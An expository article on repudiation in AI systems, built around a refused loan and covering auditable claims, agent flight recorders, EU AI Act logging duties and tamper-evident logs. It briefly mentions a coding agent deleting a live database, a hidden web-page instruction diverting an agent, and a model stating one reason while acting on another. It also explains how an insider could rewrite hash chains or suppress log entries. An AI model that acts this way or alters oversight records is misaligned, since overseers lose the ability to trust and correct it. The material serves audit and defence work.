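# Repudiation in AI systems: attributing and auditing the decisions of models that cannot explain themselves

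## What repudiation is and how an opaque model adds to it

Repudiation, in computer security, means denying an action, or responsibility for it, when no available evidence can refute the denial. Non-repudiation means that there is evidence to refute the denial and that a third party can check it. Security engineers developed both ideas with human users in mind, such as a customer who orders shares and later claims that someone else placed the order. Machine learning raises the problem again, because the people running a system may be able to prove what it did but have no way to show why.

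Take a refused loan. A woman applies on a bank's website, and the bank's software passes her details to a model, meaning a mathematical function whose internal numbers, the weights, come from training on past cases. The bank bought the model from another company. That company is the provider, and the bank, which uses the model on its customers, is the deployer. Running a trained model on an input to get an output is inference. Here inference yields a score of 0.37, the bank's cut-off is 0.50, and the woman receives a refusal by email. When she complains, she may meet any of five denials:

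- It did not happen. The bank has no trace of her application, or claims that she abandoned the form halfway.
- It was not our model. The provider accepts that something scored her, but insists that the bank was running a competitor's product.
- Nobody approved it. The head of credit never agreed to let the model refuse people without a human check.
- That was not the reason. She believes that the model marked her down for her postcode, and the bank answers that it was her income.
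- It is not our fault. The bank blames the model, and the provider blames the cut-off that the bank chose.

These denials concern the event, which model acted, authority, the reason and responsibility. This is a working division, not an established taxonomy, but it separates disputes that need different evidence. For example, a server log might settle whether she applied but be no help in the dispute over the postcode.

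### Where the term comes from

Most engineers meet repudiation as the R in STRIDE, a list of six threat types for checking a software design: spoofing (posing as someone else), tampering, repudiation, information disclosure, denial of service and elevation of privilege (gaining rights one should not have). Kohnfelder and Garg set out the list for Microsoft's product teams in *The threats to our products* (1999), which appeared in an internal journal and was not public for more than a decade. In *20 Years of STRIDE*, Adam Shostack calls the paper revolutionary because it was the first to give the search for threats a structure; his own paper from the same period only gave experts' conclusions. The threat was originally called "repudiability", but Microsoft's *Threat modeling again, STRIDE* (2007) used "repudiation".

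Kohnfelder and Garg had in mind users "who can deny a wrongdoing without any way to prove otherwise". They give three examples. An attacker tries to break into an account, and nobody audits failed logons. A user deletes sensitive files, by malice or by accident, and nobody audits access to them. A user denies having sent a message, and the receiving system never required a signature. In each example, evidence of what happened or who did it is missing. Kohnfelder and Garg do not discuss reasons in these examples, and they had little cause to, because once the security team knows which employee deleted the files, it can ask him why.

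In that paper, the denier is an "untrusted user", and the organisation that owns the system wants proof. Kohnfelder and Garg do discuss the rogue administrator, but outside the six categories, and they say a product can do very little against one. In the loan case, the bank has the strongest motive to deny, and it also runs the servers and writes the logs.

Cryptographers use the term in an older and narrower sense, which concerns signatures and message delivery. The current standard, ISO/IEC's *Information security — Non-repudiation* (2020, fourth edition), defines the aim of non-repudiation as generating, keeping and verifying evidence that can resolve a dispute over whether a claimed event or action occurred. The main services provide evidence about who sent a message (origin), whether a carrier accepted it (submission), whether the carrier delivered it (transport) and whether the recipient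 got it (delivery).

The usual tool for non-repudiation is a digital signature, a value that the holder of a secret key computes from a message and that anyone with the matching public key can check. In practice the signer signs a hash of the message, a short fixed-length value that for all practical purposes changes whenever the message does. ISO/IEC leave the arbitration of disputes out of scope, and they hold that non-repudiation makes sense only within a clearly defined security policy for a particular application and its legal environment. A valid signature proves that somebody used a certain key on a certain message. Linking the key to a person requires a policy about who holds keys, and nothing in the scheme shows why that person sent the message.

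### The argument from opacity

An opaque model is a learned model whose computation people can store and repeat but cannot interpret as a reason for its output. The claim that opacity creates a risk of repudiation seems plausible, but it depends on several premises, some stronger than others.

The argument that opaque models add to repudiation starts from an uncontroversial premise, that a denial stands unless someone can produce evidence against it that a third party can check. The second premise, that people dispute reasons as well as events and that disputing reasons counts as repudiation, is contestable. An applicant refused by a bank may agree with the bank that she applied and that it turned her down, which leaves nothing for non-repudiation in the ISO/IEC sense to settle. O'Reilly's *Repudiation and Proof*, a chapter of Shostack's book *Threats*, uses a wider definition, on which a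 party repudiates by denying some responsibility, truthfully or not. The chapter opens with the example of Darth Vader, who doesn't deny making a deal but refuses to keep it. The argument from opacity needs this wider definition. Anyone who accepts only the ISO/IEC definition can reject the second premise and conclude that opacity is a serious problem of some other kind.

The next premise is that, with ordinary software, the record and the code together show why an output followed. Suppose the bank had used a fixed rule that refused anyone whose yearly debt payments exceeded 40% of income. The record shows an income of 30,000 and payments of 13,500, which is 45%. An outsider can read the rule, state the reason for the refusal and work out that payments of 12,000 or less would have passed. If the bank claims that it refused her over an unpaid phone bill, the outsider can use the rule and the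 record to refute it.

An outsider can do only part of this exercise with a learned model. The score is *f*(*x*, *w*), where *x* is the applicant's details and *w* is the weights. Given a record of *x* and a stored copy of *w*, an outsider can compute *f* again and get 0.37 (assuming the same software and settings, which takes some care for language models). That confirms the score, and the cut-off explains why 0.37 meant a refusal. But the complete explanation of why the score was 0.37 is the arithmetic itself, which may run to millions of multiplications in a large network. Nobody wrote the weights down as a lending policy, and there may be no single weight that stands for "postcode" or "income too low", so the outsider cannot point to the line that decided the case even with the whole computation available.

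So even a perfect record can fail to refute a denial of the reason for a decision. Denials of responsibility then become harder to refute too, because fault often depends on the reason. Refusing someone for a low income is ordinary business, but discrimination law generally forbids refusing her for her ethnicity, with her postcode as a stand-in. If nobody can establish which of the two the model was doing, it is hard to say whether anyone did wrong.

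The argument does not support the other denials. A bank can log, hash and sign the output of a model that nobody understands exactly as it would the output of a spreadsheet. A hash identifies the file of weights even if nobody can interpret its contents. Approval is a human act with its own record, if the bank kept one. If the bank cannot prove that the refusal happened, which model scored the applicant or who approved the arrangement, the cause is poor record-keeping, not the complexity of neural networks. The distinction matters because "the model is a black box" is a convenient excuse for an organisation that merely has no logs.

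The difference from ordinary software is also a matter of degree. Few people could find the reason for a decision in a million lines of undocumented code. Some learned models are simple enough for anyone to read, such as a scorecard with ten weights that assigns points for income and years at the same address. The argument therefore applies to opaque models, not to machine learning in general.

A more serious objection is that investigators can find evidence about a model's reasons even when it gives no readable ones. They can run the model again with only the postcode changed. If the score then jumps above 0.50, a flat denial that the postcode mattered is hard to sustain. Explanation methods offer further evidence, though they are also flawed. Human decision-makers are also a weaker standard of comparison than people tend to assume, because a loan officer's account of his own reasons may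 be mistaken or dishonest, and nobody can repeat his decision with only the postcode changed. The objection still leaves a weaker conclusion, that opacity makes denials of the reason, and therefore of fault, hard to refute or confirm. A bank that really did refuse the woman because of her income will have trouble proving it.

### Who can deny

At least four kinds of party may deny something about a decision. The user may deny having typed an income figure on a form or having given an instruction. The deployer may deny that the decision took place, or the reason for it. The provider may deny that its model produced the output. The approver may deny having approved the model's use, or may admit approving only something narrower than what the model ended up doing.

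A model cannot repudiate anything in law, because it is not a legal person, owes no duties and cannot be bound by an agreement. The same is true of an agent, which is a language model that acts through software tools, for example by sending email or changing files. The agent's harness is the software that runs it, passes on its tool calls and usually writes its log. If asked about missing files, an agent may output "I did not delete them". That sentence may be evidence, but the denial that matters is the one made by the company that ran the agent or by the person who set it the task.

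Agents make it easier for the people around them to deny involvement in an action. OWASP's *Agentic AI* (2025), a threat guide from a software security non-profit, notes that an agent often works on a user's behalf outside the user's logged-in sessions, often under a machine account. A log entry may then identify the account without showing whether any human asked for the action.

### What security guidance means by repudiation

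Writers on machine learning security use "repudiation" in different senses, and a reader who misses this can easily buy a logging product when the problem is explaining the model's decisions.

Some threat lists for AI systems leave out repudiation. *Threat Modeling AI/ML Systems and Dependencies* (Marshall, Parikh and colleagues, 2019) lists eleven threats for Microsoft's engineers, from poisoned training data to stolen models, and matches most of them to a traditional counterpart such as denial of service. Repudiation is not among the threats or their counterparts. The closest the paper comes is two review questions, one about what telemetry a team would need to prove to customers that the model's output is trustworthy, and another about whether the team could find out why the model's confidence had suddenly dropped.

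Where practitioners do include repudiation, they often mean missing logs. Embrace The Red's *Threat modeling a machine learning system* applies STRIDE to a small demonstration system that recognises pictures of huskies. Its author remarks that people commonly forget repudiation when they go through the six STRIDE categories. In this system, the repudiation threat is an attacker who alters the model file and denies it. The author marks the threat "not mitigated", wonders whether the system has any custom logging, and elsewhere suggests signing model files and storing their hashes. These measures are sensible, but they would work equally well for conventional software such as a payroll database.

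*Modeling Threats to AI-ML Systems Using STRIDE* (Mauri and Damiani, 2022) redefines non-repudiation for machine learning. Its method, STRIDE-AI, identifies the security properties needed by each asset in the life of a model, such as its training data or its weights. Non-repudiation here means that nobody can deny that a model's output came from that model. This definition covers the denial "it was not our model" but not "that was not the reason". It is also very close to the paper's definition of authenticity, which is that the output verifiably came from the model.

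Their general tables apply non-repudiation only to deployed models. In Mauri and Damiani's earlier conference paper, *STRIDE-AI*, a worked example about predicting equipment failures at solar power plants also applies it to the incoming data, the model's parameters and the stream of results. The wider version suits the loan better, because proof that a certain model produced 0.37 is of little use if the bank can still deny which details went in.

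OWASP's guide is the one most likely to mislead on this point, because its entry names both problems but its scenarios and remedies address only logging. According to OWASP, "Repudiation and Untraceability" arises when nobody can trace or account for an agent's actions, owing to insufficient logging or a lack of transparency in how the agent decides. The longer description lists opaque decision-making among the aggravating factors. All three scenarios, however, are about logs: an attacker manipulates a financial system's records to hide unauthorised transactions, an attacker triggers a security agent in ways that leave little trace, and a regulated company ends up with incomplete audit trails because its logging keeps failing. OWASP recommends comprehensive logging, cryptographic verification, richer metadata, real-time monitoring and signed logs that nobody can alter. An organisation could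 adopt all of these measures and still be unable to explain a decision it had recorded reliably.

OWASP also publishes a scoring system for the risks of agents, in which "Agent Untraceability" is ninth in a list of ten core risks ordered roughly from most to least severe. Under a different heading, tool misuse, OWASP asks for logs of which agent called which tool, when, with what parameters and "for what purpose". A harness can usually record only the purpose that the language model wrote down, which may not be the real cause of the action.

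*AI and machine learning*, a short lesson in Shostack's video course on repudiation, is the clearest example of guidance that is about missing reasons. Shostack observes that the results of many deep learning systems are hard to understand, and that people will want to understand, contest or reject some of the decisions. Merchants will want details when a payment processor's AI refuses their transactions, and people whose email a spam filter blocks will want to know why. The merchant is rejecting what someone else's system did to him, and may be right to, whereas the user in Kohnfelder and Garg's paper denies his own actions. Shostack recommends explaining the decisions, and warns that this is not always cheap or easy. But the payment processor has an interest in how its model is judged, so the merchant has as much reason to doubt its explanation as he had to doubt the refusal.

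## Deciding what must be provable and what to record

Before the system makes any decisions, the bank in the loan case has to decide what it wants to be able to prove, because it cannot add a missing field to last March's records once a complaint arrives. It can first draw how data moves through the system, then list what each party could later deny, and then turn each denial into a claim that someone can check. These claims determine which fields to record. If the bank starts with whatever the logging software collects by default, it won't find out which disputes the log can settle until one arises.

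### From data flows to denials

Microsoft's *Complete AI threat modeling*, a guide for teams that build AI systems, recommends mapping the real architecture, including how the software assembles a prompt, what it retrieves from memory or outside sources, which tools it calls and where people approve actions. It also recommends marking trust boundaries, where data passes between components with different levels of trust. The guide suggests logging as a way to attribute actions, but it doesn't include a step for identifying who might deny what, so teams have to add one.

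In the loan case, the applicant's browser sends a form to the bank's server. The server requests a report from a credit bureau, and a conversion program turns the form and the report into the numbers the model takes as input. The model returns 0.37, and the bank's software compares this with 0.50. A credit officer may look at the file, and an outside company emails the refusal.

At each of these handovers, the engineers list what the parties on either side could later deny. The map also includes parties other than the applicant, the bank and the provider. The credit bureau may deny having reported a missed payment, and the officer may deny having seen the file. The list must also include what the bank itself might deny, such as that the postcode affected the decision. This is easy to forget when the bank's own engineers write the list.

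### Turning a denial into an auditable claim

A denial is usually too loose to test as it stands. According to Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, a claim is auditable when it specifies four things before anyone gives a verdict:

- the policy, and which version of it
- the actions and the period that the claim covers
- the records that the check requires, which must be obtainable from named writers
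- the rule for deciding

Zhao adapts this from assurance engagements, in which an accountant checks before accepting the job whether there are suitable criteria to judge by and whether the evidence can be obtained. The definition requires named writers because how far a record can be trusted depends on who wrote it and who could change it. A claim such as "our agent is safe" can be seen to fail the definition without reading any logs.

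Zhao allows three verdicts on a claim that every action in scope meets a policy. The claim is contradicted if the records show that at least one genuine action in scope broke the policy. If the breach is an absence, such as a missing approval, the record that should hold the approval must be complete for the period. The claim is supported if there is evidence that the records captured every action in scope, and each of those actions conforms. Otherwise, the claim is undecidable, and the auditor names the missing record.

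Zhao applies the worksheet to an agent that sends external emails, but it also suits the bank. Suppose the bank's website states that "a person reviews every loan we refuse". The statement doesn't specify a policy, period or record. An auditable version would be "every refusal we emailed to an online applicant in March 2026 met our review policy R-2, version 4".

| Element | Entry for the bank's claim |
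|---|---|
| Policy and version | R-2, version 4: a credit officer, signed in under her own name, opens the application and confirms the refusal before the bank sends it |
| Actions and period | Refusals emailed to online applicants, 1–31 March 2026 |
| Records and writers | Review log (the bank's IT department); delivery log (the outside email company) |
| Decision rule | Match every refusal in the delivery log to an earlier confirmation in the review log, then apply the three verdicts |
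| Out of reach | Whether the officer read the file with any care |

The new claim is narrower than the old one, since it leaves out people who applied by telephone or in a branch, but an auditor can now test it. Suppose the delivery log lists 412 refusals. If the review log is complete for March and holds confirmations for only 411 of them, the logs contradict the claim, even if other records are missing. If all 412 match and the bank can show that the delivery log is complete, the logs support the claim.

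Now suppose that the IT department lost the review log for 9 March while moving servers, that 14 refusals went out that day, and that the other 398 match. The claim is then undecidable. An auditor would be wrong to report 14 breaches, because the reviews may have taken place, though the lost log is itself a fault. A screenshot of the bank's settings showing the review step switched on wouldn't settle the claim, because only records of the run show what the software did.

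Even when the dispute is over the reason for a decision, the bank can make a modest claim of this sort. The woman says that the bank refused her because of her postcode. The bank can claim that, with the model and cut-off in force that day, no other postcode in its lending area would have brought her score to 0.50. This doesn't explain why she scored 0.37, but an auditor can check it with her full input, the model's weights and the cut-off, so the bank needs to keep all three.

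Zhao did not test the method on a working system, and the records in the worked case are invented for teaching. The method also fails for some policies. For example, whether an agent's replies "disclose no identifying information" cannot be checked from a log field, because somebody has to judge what each reply means. The definition is most useful for policies about whether a step took place, who took it and when.

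### What an agent's record has to bind

An agent may take thousands of actions in a run, so its operator must first choose which ones to account for. *Computer Science Conferences Should Require Nonrepudiable Experimental Results* (Keita and Homan, 2026) includes that choice in its definition of agent nonrepudiation. The paper is mainly about fabricated research results but extends its argument to agents.

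They begin with a designation *D*, a test that selects the actions to account for, such as tool calls, file writes, messages and the creation of sub-agents. For every executed action *x*ₖ with *D*(*x*ₖ) = 1, the record must contain an entry *e*ₖ that binds together:

- the identity *α*ₖ of the agent that performed the action
- its content (*ι*ₖ, *ω*ₖ), meaning the inputs and outputs observed at the time
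- its position in the order of the session

If anyone, including the agent or its operator, denies or alters any of the three after the session, a verifier must reject the record and locate the altered entry. Position matters because, if an agent deleted a folder and then asked for permission, an operator with a loosely ordered log could claim that it asked first. When several agents work at once, there may be no single order, so Keita and Homan accept a partial order and require each entry to name the agent that acted.

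The content guarantee covers what the recorder logged at the time, not whether a second run would give the same output, because agents' outputs do not reproduce bit for bit on the hardware that runs them. The definition also requires that no designated action can take effect before its entry exists. Instructing the agent to keep a log doesn't meet this requirement, since a bug or a dishonest operator could let the action through without an entry.

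The guarantee covers only what is in *D*. If the operator designates file writes but not messages, the system can satisfy the definition and keep no record of an email. The definition also doesn't cover approvals or reasons, and it identifies the agent but not necessarily the version of the language model behind it. It deals well with denials that an event happened, but only partly with the claim that "it was not our model".

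### The eight fields of the Agent Flight Recorder

*Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) is more specific about what an entry should contain. It describes a recorder that stores eight fields for each action. The right-hand column below, which is not from the paper, relates the fields to the five denials.

| Field | What the recorder stores | Denial it bears on |
|---|---|---|
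| Intent | The tool and arguments that the model proposed | Event |
| Policy evaluation | Which automatic checks examined the proposal, their verdicts, and the policy version | Authority |
| Human approval | Whether anyone approved, who, when, and the prompt that person saw | Authority |
| Execution | The exact command or call that went to the tool | Event |
| Effects | The returned value, change, outside response or error | Event, responsibility |
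| Context provenance | Retrieved sources with their hashes, earlier tool outputs, and whether the system was a test or a live one | Reason |
| Code provenance | Hashes of the agent program, its tool wrappers and its add-on packages | Which model (in part) |
| Delegation provenance | Which agent asked for the action, the matching entry in that agent's log, and the authority it passed on | Authority, responsibility |

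One incident that Bindschaedler and colleagues consider is a coding agent deleting a company's live database. Suppose the model proposed deleting a table in the test database, and a faulty wrapper sent the command to the live one. A log with a single "action" field would record either the proposed command or the executed one, but not both. Separate fields for intent and execution let an investigator see where the command changed. The effects field records the observable outcome, not the agent's interpretation of it. For approvals, the paper recommends a cryptographic signature or token that ties the approver to the specific action, because a name in a text field is easy to forge.

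None of the schema's eight field descriptions mentions the language model's version, settings or seed (the number that fixes its random choices of words). Code provenance identifies the agent program, but the same program can call a different model next week. Zhao requires identifiers for the model, the tool definitions and controls such as the approval gate before anyone can support the claim that "the deployed agent is the one we documented". An operator who adopts the eight fields should add all of these. Bindschaedler and colleagues also say that completeness is not one of their goals. Their cryptography protects entries that reach the recorder but doesn't ensure that every action is recorded.

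### Fields for a decision without an agent

A scoring model takes no actions, so most of the eight fields fall away. What remains must be exact enough for someone to run the model again and get the same answer. Besides the output and the time, the operator needs seven items, two of which matter mainly for language models:

- The model version, as a hash of the weights file. A name such as "credit-v3" is not enough, because somebody can give the same name to a new file.
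- The full input, both as the applicant typed it and as the model received it. Between the two, the bank's software may have filled a blank field with an average.
- The settings, including software versions. For a language model these include the standing instructions and the temperature, which controls how random its choice of words is.
- The seed, if the model makes random choices at all. Most credit models do not.
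- Any retrieved material, such as the credit bureau's report as it stood that day. A link will not do, since the bureau may correct its file a week later.
- The threshold in force, and who set it.
- The human reviewer, with the time, what she saw on her screen and what she decided.

A simple way to test whether an item is needed is to remove it and see which denial becomes possible again. Without the threshold, for example, the bank can prove that the score was 0.37 but not that 0.37 meant a refusal on that date. Without a record of the reviewer's screen, it can prove that an officer clicked "confirm" but not whether the screen showed her anything except the score.

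Such a record could expose a great deal of personal data. Keita and Homan show one way to limit who sees it. Their tool, K-Veritas, records a research run's source code, computing environment and printed output, computes a single hash over the whole session, and sends only that hash to an outside service for signing, so the service never sees the data. A bank could use the same technique to make later changes to a loan file detectable without showing the file to anyone, but it would still have to keep the file, because nobody can rerun a model from a hash.

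### Whether to record reasoning text

Many language models write intermediate text, known as a chain of thought, before they answer or act. Bindschaedler and colleagues' recorder keeps the action that the model proposed but deliberately leaves out the chain of thought. They argue that this text varies between providers and between versions of a model, that it raises privacy and intellectual property problems, and that the model's provider may forbid customers by contract to log it.

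Other guidance asks agent developers to do the opposite and log how the agent broke down its goal, which plans it rejected and how retrieved information affected its decisions. The argument is that an agent's harm often comes from a long chain of steps, and a list of tool calls doesn't show the alternatives the agent passed over. If a hidden instruction in a web page diverted the agent from its task, the change may show first in the reasoning text. An investigator also cannot count on recovering that text later, since a second run may produce different words.

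The instability of reasoning text seems the weakest objection to recording it. A recorder only has to store the text, and it stores emails and web pages that vary just as much. Instability does make reasoning text a poor structured field, because an auditor cannot search it or compare it across models as they can a recipient's address. Privacy is a stronger objection, because an agent handling a sick-leave request may write several paragraphs about somebody's illness before giving a one-line reply. A contract that forbids logging the text also binds the operator, however useful the text would be.

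Much of the disagreement depends on what a stored chain of thought is supposed to prove. It is good evidence that the model produced those words at that point in the run, but much weaker evidence that the words caused the action, because a model can write one reason and act on another influence. The text is therefore unlikely to refute someone who denies that the stated reason was the real one. There is a stronger case for keeping it as a source of leads for an investigation.

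For consequential actions, it is probably sensible to keep the reasoning text, where the contract allows it, but store it separately from the main record. The Flight Recorder's design already supports this, since it keeps sensitive content in encrypted storage and puts only a hash of that content in the log. An operator could store reasoning text the same way, label it as written by the model, and delete it sooner than the rest of the record.

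### What the law and the draft standards require

The main legal duty to log comes from the EU's AI Act. The European Commission's *Article 12* states that high-risk systems "shall technically allow for the automatic recording of events (logs)" over their lifetime. High-risk is the Act's category for uses that can seriously affect people, and the National Law Review notes that it includes credit assessment. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 12 Record-Keeping* reproduces the three purposes the logs must serve, which are identifying situations in which the system may present a risk or undergo a substantial modification, helping the provider monitor the system after sale, and monitoring its operation.

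None of these purposes is to settle a dispute with one applicant. The Act also gives no specific guidance on which data to record, according to the appliedAI Institute's *Record-keeping*. Article 12 does contain one concrete list, which includes the period of each use and the identity of the people who verified the results, but it applies only to certain biometric systems. BAUER GROUP's *Record-Keeping*, a company's compliance page, wrongly presents this list as a minimum for every high-risk system. A bank could therefore comply with Article 12 and still lack the record needed to answer the woman's complaint.

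The duty does not yet apply, because the EU postponed it in July 2026 through an amending law, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026). *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026), by the privacy think tank FPF, gives the new dates. The rules for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include credit, moved from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For AI inside products already covered by EU safety law, such as medical devices, the date is 2 August 2028. *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, a summary by the law firm Cuatrecasas, adds that the new law also clarifies a grace period in Article 111(2), so a bank with an older system should check whether that system qualifies.

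Technical standards could supply the detail that Article 12 lacks, but the two most relevant were still drafts in September 2026. ISO/IEC 24970, on logging for AI systems, reached stage 50.20, the final vote on a draft, on 28 August. The European standards bodies listed prEN 18229-1, also on logging, as "Under Approval" on 29 September. Zhao reports both dates but had access to neither text, so it remains unclear whether either standard specifies the records that would settle a dispute.

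The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes technical standards for the internet, also has a draft for agents. *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026) proposed ways to identify agents and control what they may do. An IETF working group adopted the proposal and by September had replaced it with its own draft, the AI Identity Management System (AIMS). AIMS is a work in progress and creates no legal duty.

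The July text of the proposal, under the short title IETF's *AI-Auth* (2026), already set a minimum for audit logs. Each event must record:

- the agent's authenticated identifier
- the user or system on whose behalf it acts, if there is one
- the tool or resource
- the action requested and whether the system authorised it
- the time and an identifier that links related entries
- any risk assessment that influenced the decision
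- any later withdrawal of access, and its cause

The list has no field for the action's arguments, and Zhao finds the same omission in AIMS. So a log could meet the minimum by recording that an authorised agent asked to send an email at 15:40, without recording the recipient or the attachment. If the operator later claims that the email went to the firm's own lawyer, the seven fields contain nothing to disprove it. A separate proposal submitted to the IETF would partly address this by tying each authorisation to a hash of the request the agent actually sent. Until something like this becomes standard, operators should log the arguments anyway.

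### How long to keep the record

Article 19 of the AI Act, in the text published by artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires providers to keep the logs under their control for a period appropriate to the system's purpose, and for at least six months, unless other law provides otherwise. Financial institutions that act as providers keep these logs with the records that financial services law already requires. Article 26(6) sets the same six-month minimum for deployers. Flux Point Studios, a software vendor, points out that Article 18 requires providers to keep their technical documentation for ten years. So a year after a decision, a provider might still be able to show in detail how it designed the model but have no record of what the model did with one woman's application.

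Six months is short compared with the time people usually have to sue. Suppose the bank refuses her on 10 January 2028 and deletes its logs on 10 July. In Germany, the ordinary limit for a civil claim is three years from the end of the year in which the claimant learned of it, so she could sue until the end of 2031. In England and Wales, a claim for breach of contract normally expires after six years, and the limits in EU product liability law are also counted in years. Some discrimination claims expire within months, but a bank that deletes its logs after six months will often destroy evidence while a claim is still possible, including evidence that would have cleared the bank.

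The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), however, limits personal data to what is necessary for a stated purpose and forbids keeping it in identifiable form for longer than that purpose requires. Flux Point Studios recommends logging only what the three purposes require and replacing names with codes where possible, which it calls the conservative reading of Article 12. This is prudent for the Article 12 log, but it would leave out much of what an individual dispute requires. Minimisation also protects people from harm, because six years of full loan applications would attract thieves.

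The conflict is limited because what is necessary depends on the purpose, and the GDPR recognises bringing or defending legal claims as a purpose. It allows an organisation to refuse a request for erasure where it needs the data for a legal claim. But the organisation cannot keep everything just because somebody might sue. It has to explain why it needs each field, and the list of auditable claims can help it do so. For example, a bank has a reason to keep an applicant's income if the decision rule for some likely dispute uses it, but should not log her browser history if no rule uses that. Zhao likewise limits the independent copy of a record to the fields that the decision rule needs.

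A bank might therefore keep the full input and the retrieved material in encrypted storage until the time limit for the most likely claims has passed, and let very few people open them. It should keep the weights for as long as the inputs, because neither is much use without the other. When the time limit has passed, it can delete the contents and leave the hashes in the log, so that the log can still be verified. Before hashing a short value such as an income, the bank needs to mix in a secret random number, or anyone could recover the income from the hash by trying every plausible figure. If a complaint arrives before the time limit, the bank must suspend deletion of the file it concerns.

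The bank needs to keep records of its refusals and at least a sample of its acceptances, even though accepted applicants seldom complain. To find out whether the bank treated one group worse than another, an auditor has to compare the people it refused with the people it accepted.

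## Keeping the record unaltered and complete

A bank can keep every field it needs for six years and still have to convince the applicant's lawyer that the log is unaltered and complete. The lawyer may question the log's integrity, suspecting that somebody changed an entry after the bank wrote it, or its completeness, suspecting that an event was never recorded. Cryptography can largely settle questions of integrity, as long as somebody outside the bank holds a small piece of data. It does very little for completeness, so a log that its vendor advertises as tamper-proof may still lack an important entry.

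### Chains, signatures, anchors and trees

Suppose the log of the woman's application has four entries:

1. At 10:02 the application arrives.
2. At 10:03 the model returns 0.37.
3. At 10:20 a credit officer notes that the income figure looks wrong.
4. At 10:31 the bank emails the refusal.

In a hash chain, every entry contains the hash of the entry before it. Entry 2 contains the hash of entry 1, and entry 3 contains the hash of entry 2, so the last hash depends on everything in the log. An auditor recomputes each hash and compares it with the copy in the next entry.

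Entry 3 is awkward for the bank, since it suggests that the bank refused her on a figure its own officer doubted. An employee who wants to be rid of it has three options:

- He deletes entry 3. Entry 4 still contains *H*(entry 3), but the entry before it is now entry 2, which has a different hash. The chain breaks, and the auditor can see where.
- He rewrites everything from entry 3 onwards. He changes the officer's note to "no concerns", computes the new hash and puts it into entry 4. All the links match again, so the chain verifies. The hash function is public, so he needs no secret to do this.
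- He arranges beforehand for the software not to log officers' notes. Entry 3 never exists, the refusal follows directly after the score, and every check passes because the chain is a perfectly good chain of three entries.

The bank can also sign the latest hash, which stops an intruder who can edit the log but doesn't have the signing key. The bank itself can still rewrite the chain and sign the new version.

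Anchoring means giving the latest hash to an outside party before any dispute begins. If the bank sends the hash of entry 4 to a timestamping company at 10:32 and somebody rewrites entry 3 a month later, the recomputed hash of entry 4 will not match the one the company holds. Anyone with access to the log can still rewrite entries made since the last anchor without being detected, so anchoring more often leaves fewer entries exposed. If nobody wrote entry 3 in the first place, anchoring will not reveal the omission, because the company holds the correct hash of an incomplete log.

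With a simple chain, proving one entry to an outsider means supplying every later entry too, so that he can follow the links to the anchored hash. In a busy bank, that would show the woman's lawyer other customers' files. A Merkle tree avoids this. The bank hashes each entry, hashes the results in pairs, and repeats this until a single hash remains, known as the root. For the four entries:

*h*₁₂ = *H*(*h*₁, *h*₂), *h*₃₄ = *H*(*h*₃, *h*₄), root = *H*(*h*₁₂, *h*₃₄)

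To prove that entry 3 belongs to the log, the bank supplies the entry, *h*₄ and *h*₁₂. The lawyer computes *h*₃ from the entry, combines it with *h*₄ to get *h*₃₄, combines that with *h*₁₂, and compares the result with the anchored root. A proof for a log of four entries needs two supporting hashes, and each doubling of the log adds one more. A proof for one of 1,024 (2¹⁰) entries therefore needs ten. The common function SHA-256 produces 32-byte hashes, so ten hashes take up 320 bytes.

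*NovaFabric* (Seyedkazemi Ardebili, 2026) traces these techniques from Haber and Stornetta's linked timestamps of 1991 to Certificate Transparency, a system of public logs for the certificates that identify websites. The designers of Certificate Transparency noticed that a dishonest log operator can show two auditors different histories, each internally consistent, so that neither auditor can detect the attack alone. NovaFabric, a system for recording agent runs, counters this by having independent witnesses sign each root.

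### How well the Flight Recorder detects tampering

Bindschaedler and colleagues combined these parts in their Agent Flight Recorder and measured what each one adds. The recorder links all events in a hash chain. In the main tests it also builds a Merkle tree over every 100 events, with root *M*ₜ for batch *t*, and links the batches by computing

*R*ₜ = *H*(*M*ₜ ‖ *R*ₜ₋₁)

where ‖ means joining two values end to end. If somebody deletes a whole batch, the next *R* no longer fits. The recorder then publishes *R*ₜ on a public blockchain, along with a pointer to the previous root, and keeps the events themselves private.

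For a simulated agent making 10,000 tool calls, the full system took a median of 48 microseconds and 512 bytes per event. Bindschaedler and colleagues describe the 48 microseconds as added time, but their plain logging already took 20.3 microseconds and 272 bytes, so the full system added closer to 27 microseconds. Roughly one event in a hundred took about 30 milliseconds because the recorder had to close a batch and sign a blockchain transaction, which a production system could do in the background. These delays are short compared with the time an agent spends waiting for a web page.

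To measure detection, they attacked the log at ten positions, including the last two entries.

| Attack | Plain log | Hash chain | Chain and Merkle tree | With anchoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edit an entry | 0% | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| Delete an entry | 0% | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| Swap two entries | 0% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Present a second history | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% |

The verifier raised no false alarms and detected edits at nine of ten positions (90%), missing only the final entry. No later entry contains the final entry's hash, so the verifier has nothing to check it against. This gap matters because an intruder who has just done something wrong will want to change the most recent entry. The Merkle layer closes the gap by storing the hash of every entry when a batch ends.

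The reassuring results in the third column come from edits that left the later hashes and the stored tree unchanged. An attacker who rebuilt both would pass the check, as the employee did when he rewrote everything from entry 3. The bottom row comes closest to testing such an attacker. A second history recorded from scratch is internally consistent, and the verifier caught it only by comparing it with roots already on the blockchain. When the suspect runs the recorder, only the column with anchoring is relevant.

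Anchoring is cheap on the right network. At the fees that Bindschaedler and colleagues assume, anchoring 100,000 events in batches of 100 costs $6,885 on Ethereum's main network and $2.30 on a secondary network built on top of it. At one event a second, batches of 100 leave a 100-second window in which an intruder could alter the record. Batches of ten shorten the window to ten seconds and raise the cost on the secondary network to $22.95. An operator could also delay its anchors on purpose, so someone has to check that they arrive on schedule. If the bank loses an entry, the anchored hash shows only that the entry once existed.

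### When a valid record is false or has gaps

Seyedkazemi Ardebili measured completeness for NovaFabric, which signs, timestamps and logs the record of each run. NovaFabric captured every model call the tests expected, and every expected tool call made through MCP, a common protocol for connecting models to tools. But completeness averaged only 0.652 over ten scenarios when measured against all the types of evidence each should have produced, because the software doesn't yet capture some categories of event. Seyedkazemi Ardebili also warns that whoever holds the signing key can sign a false record, and no later check will detect it.

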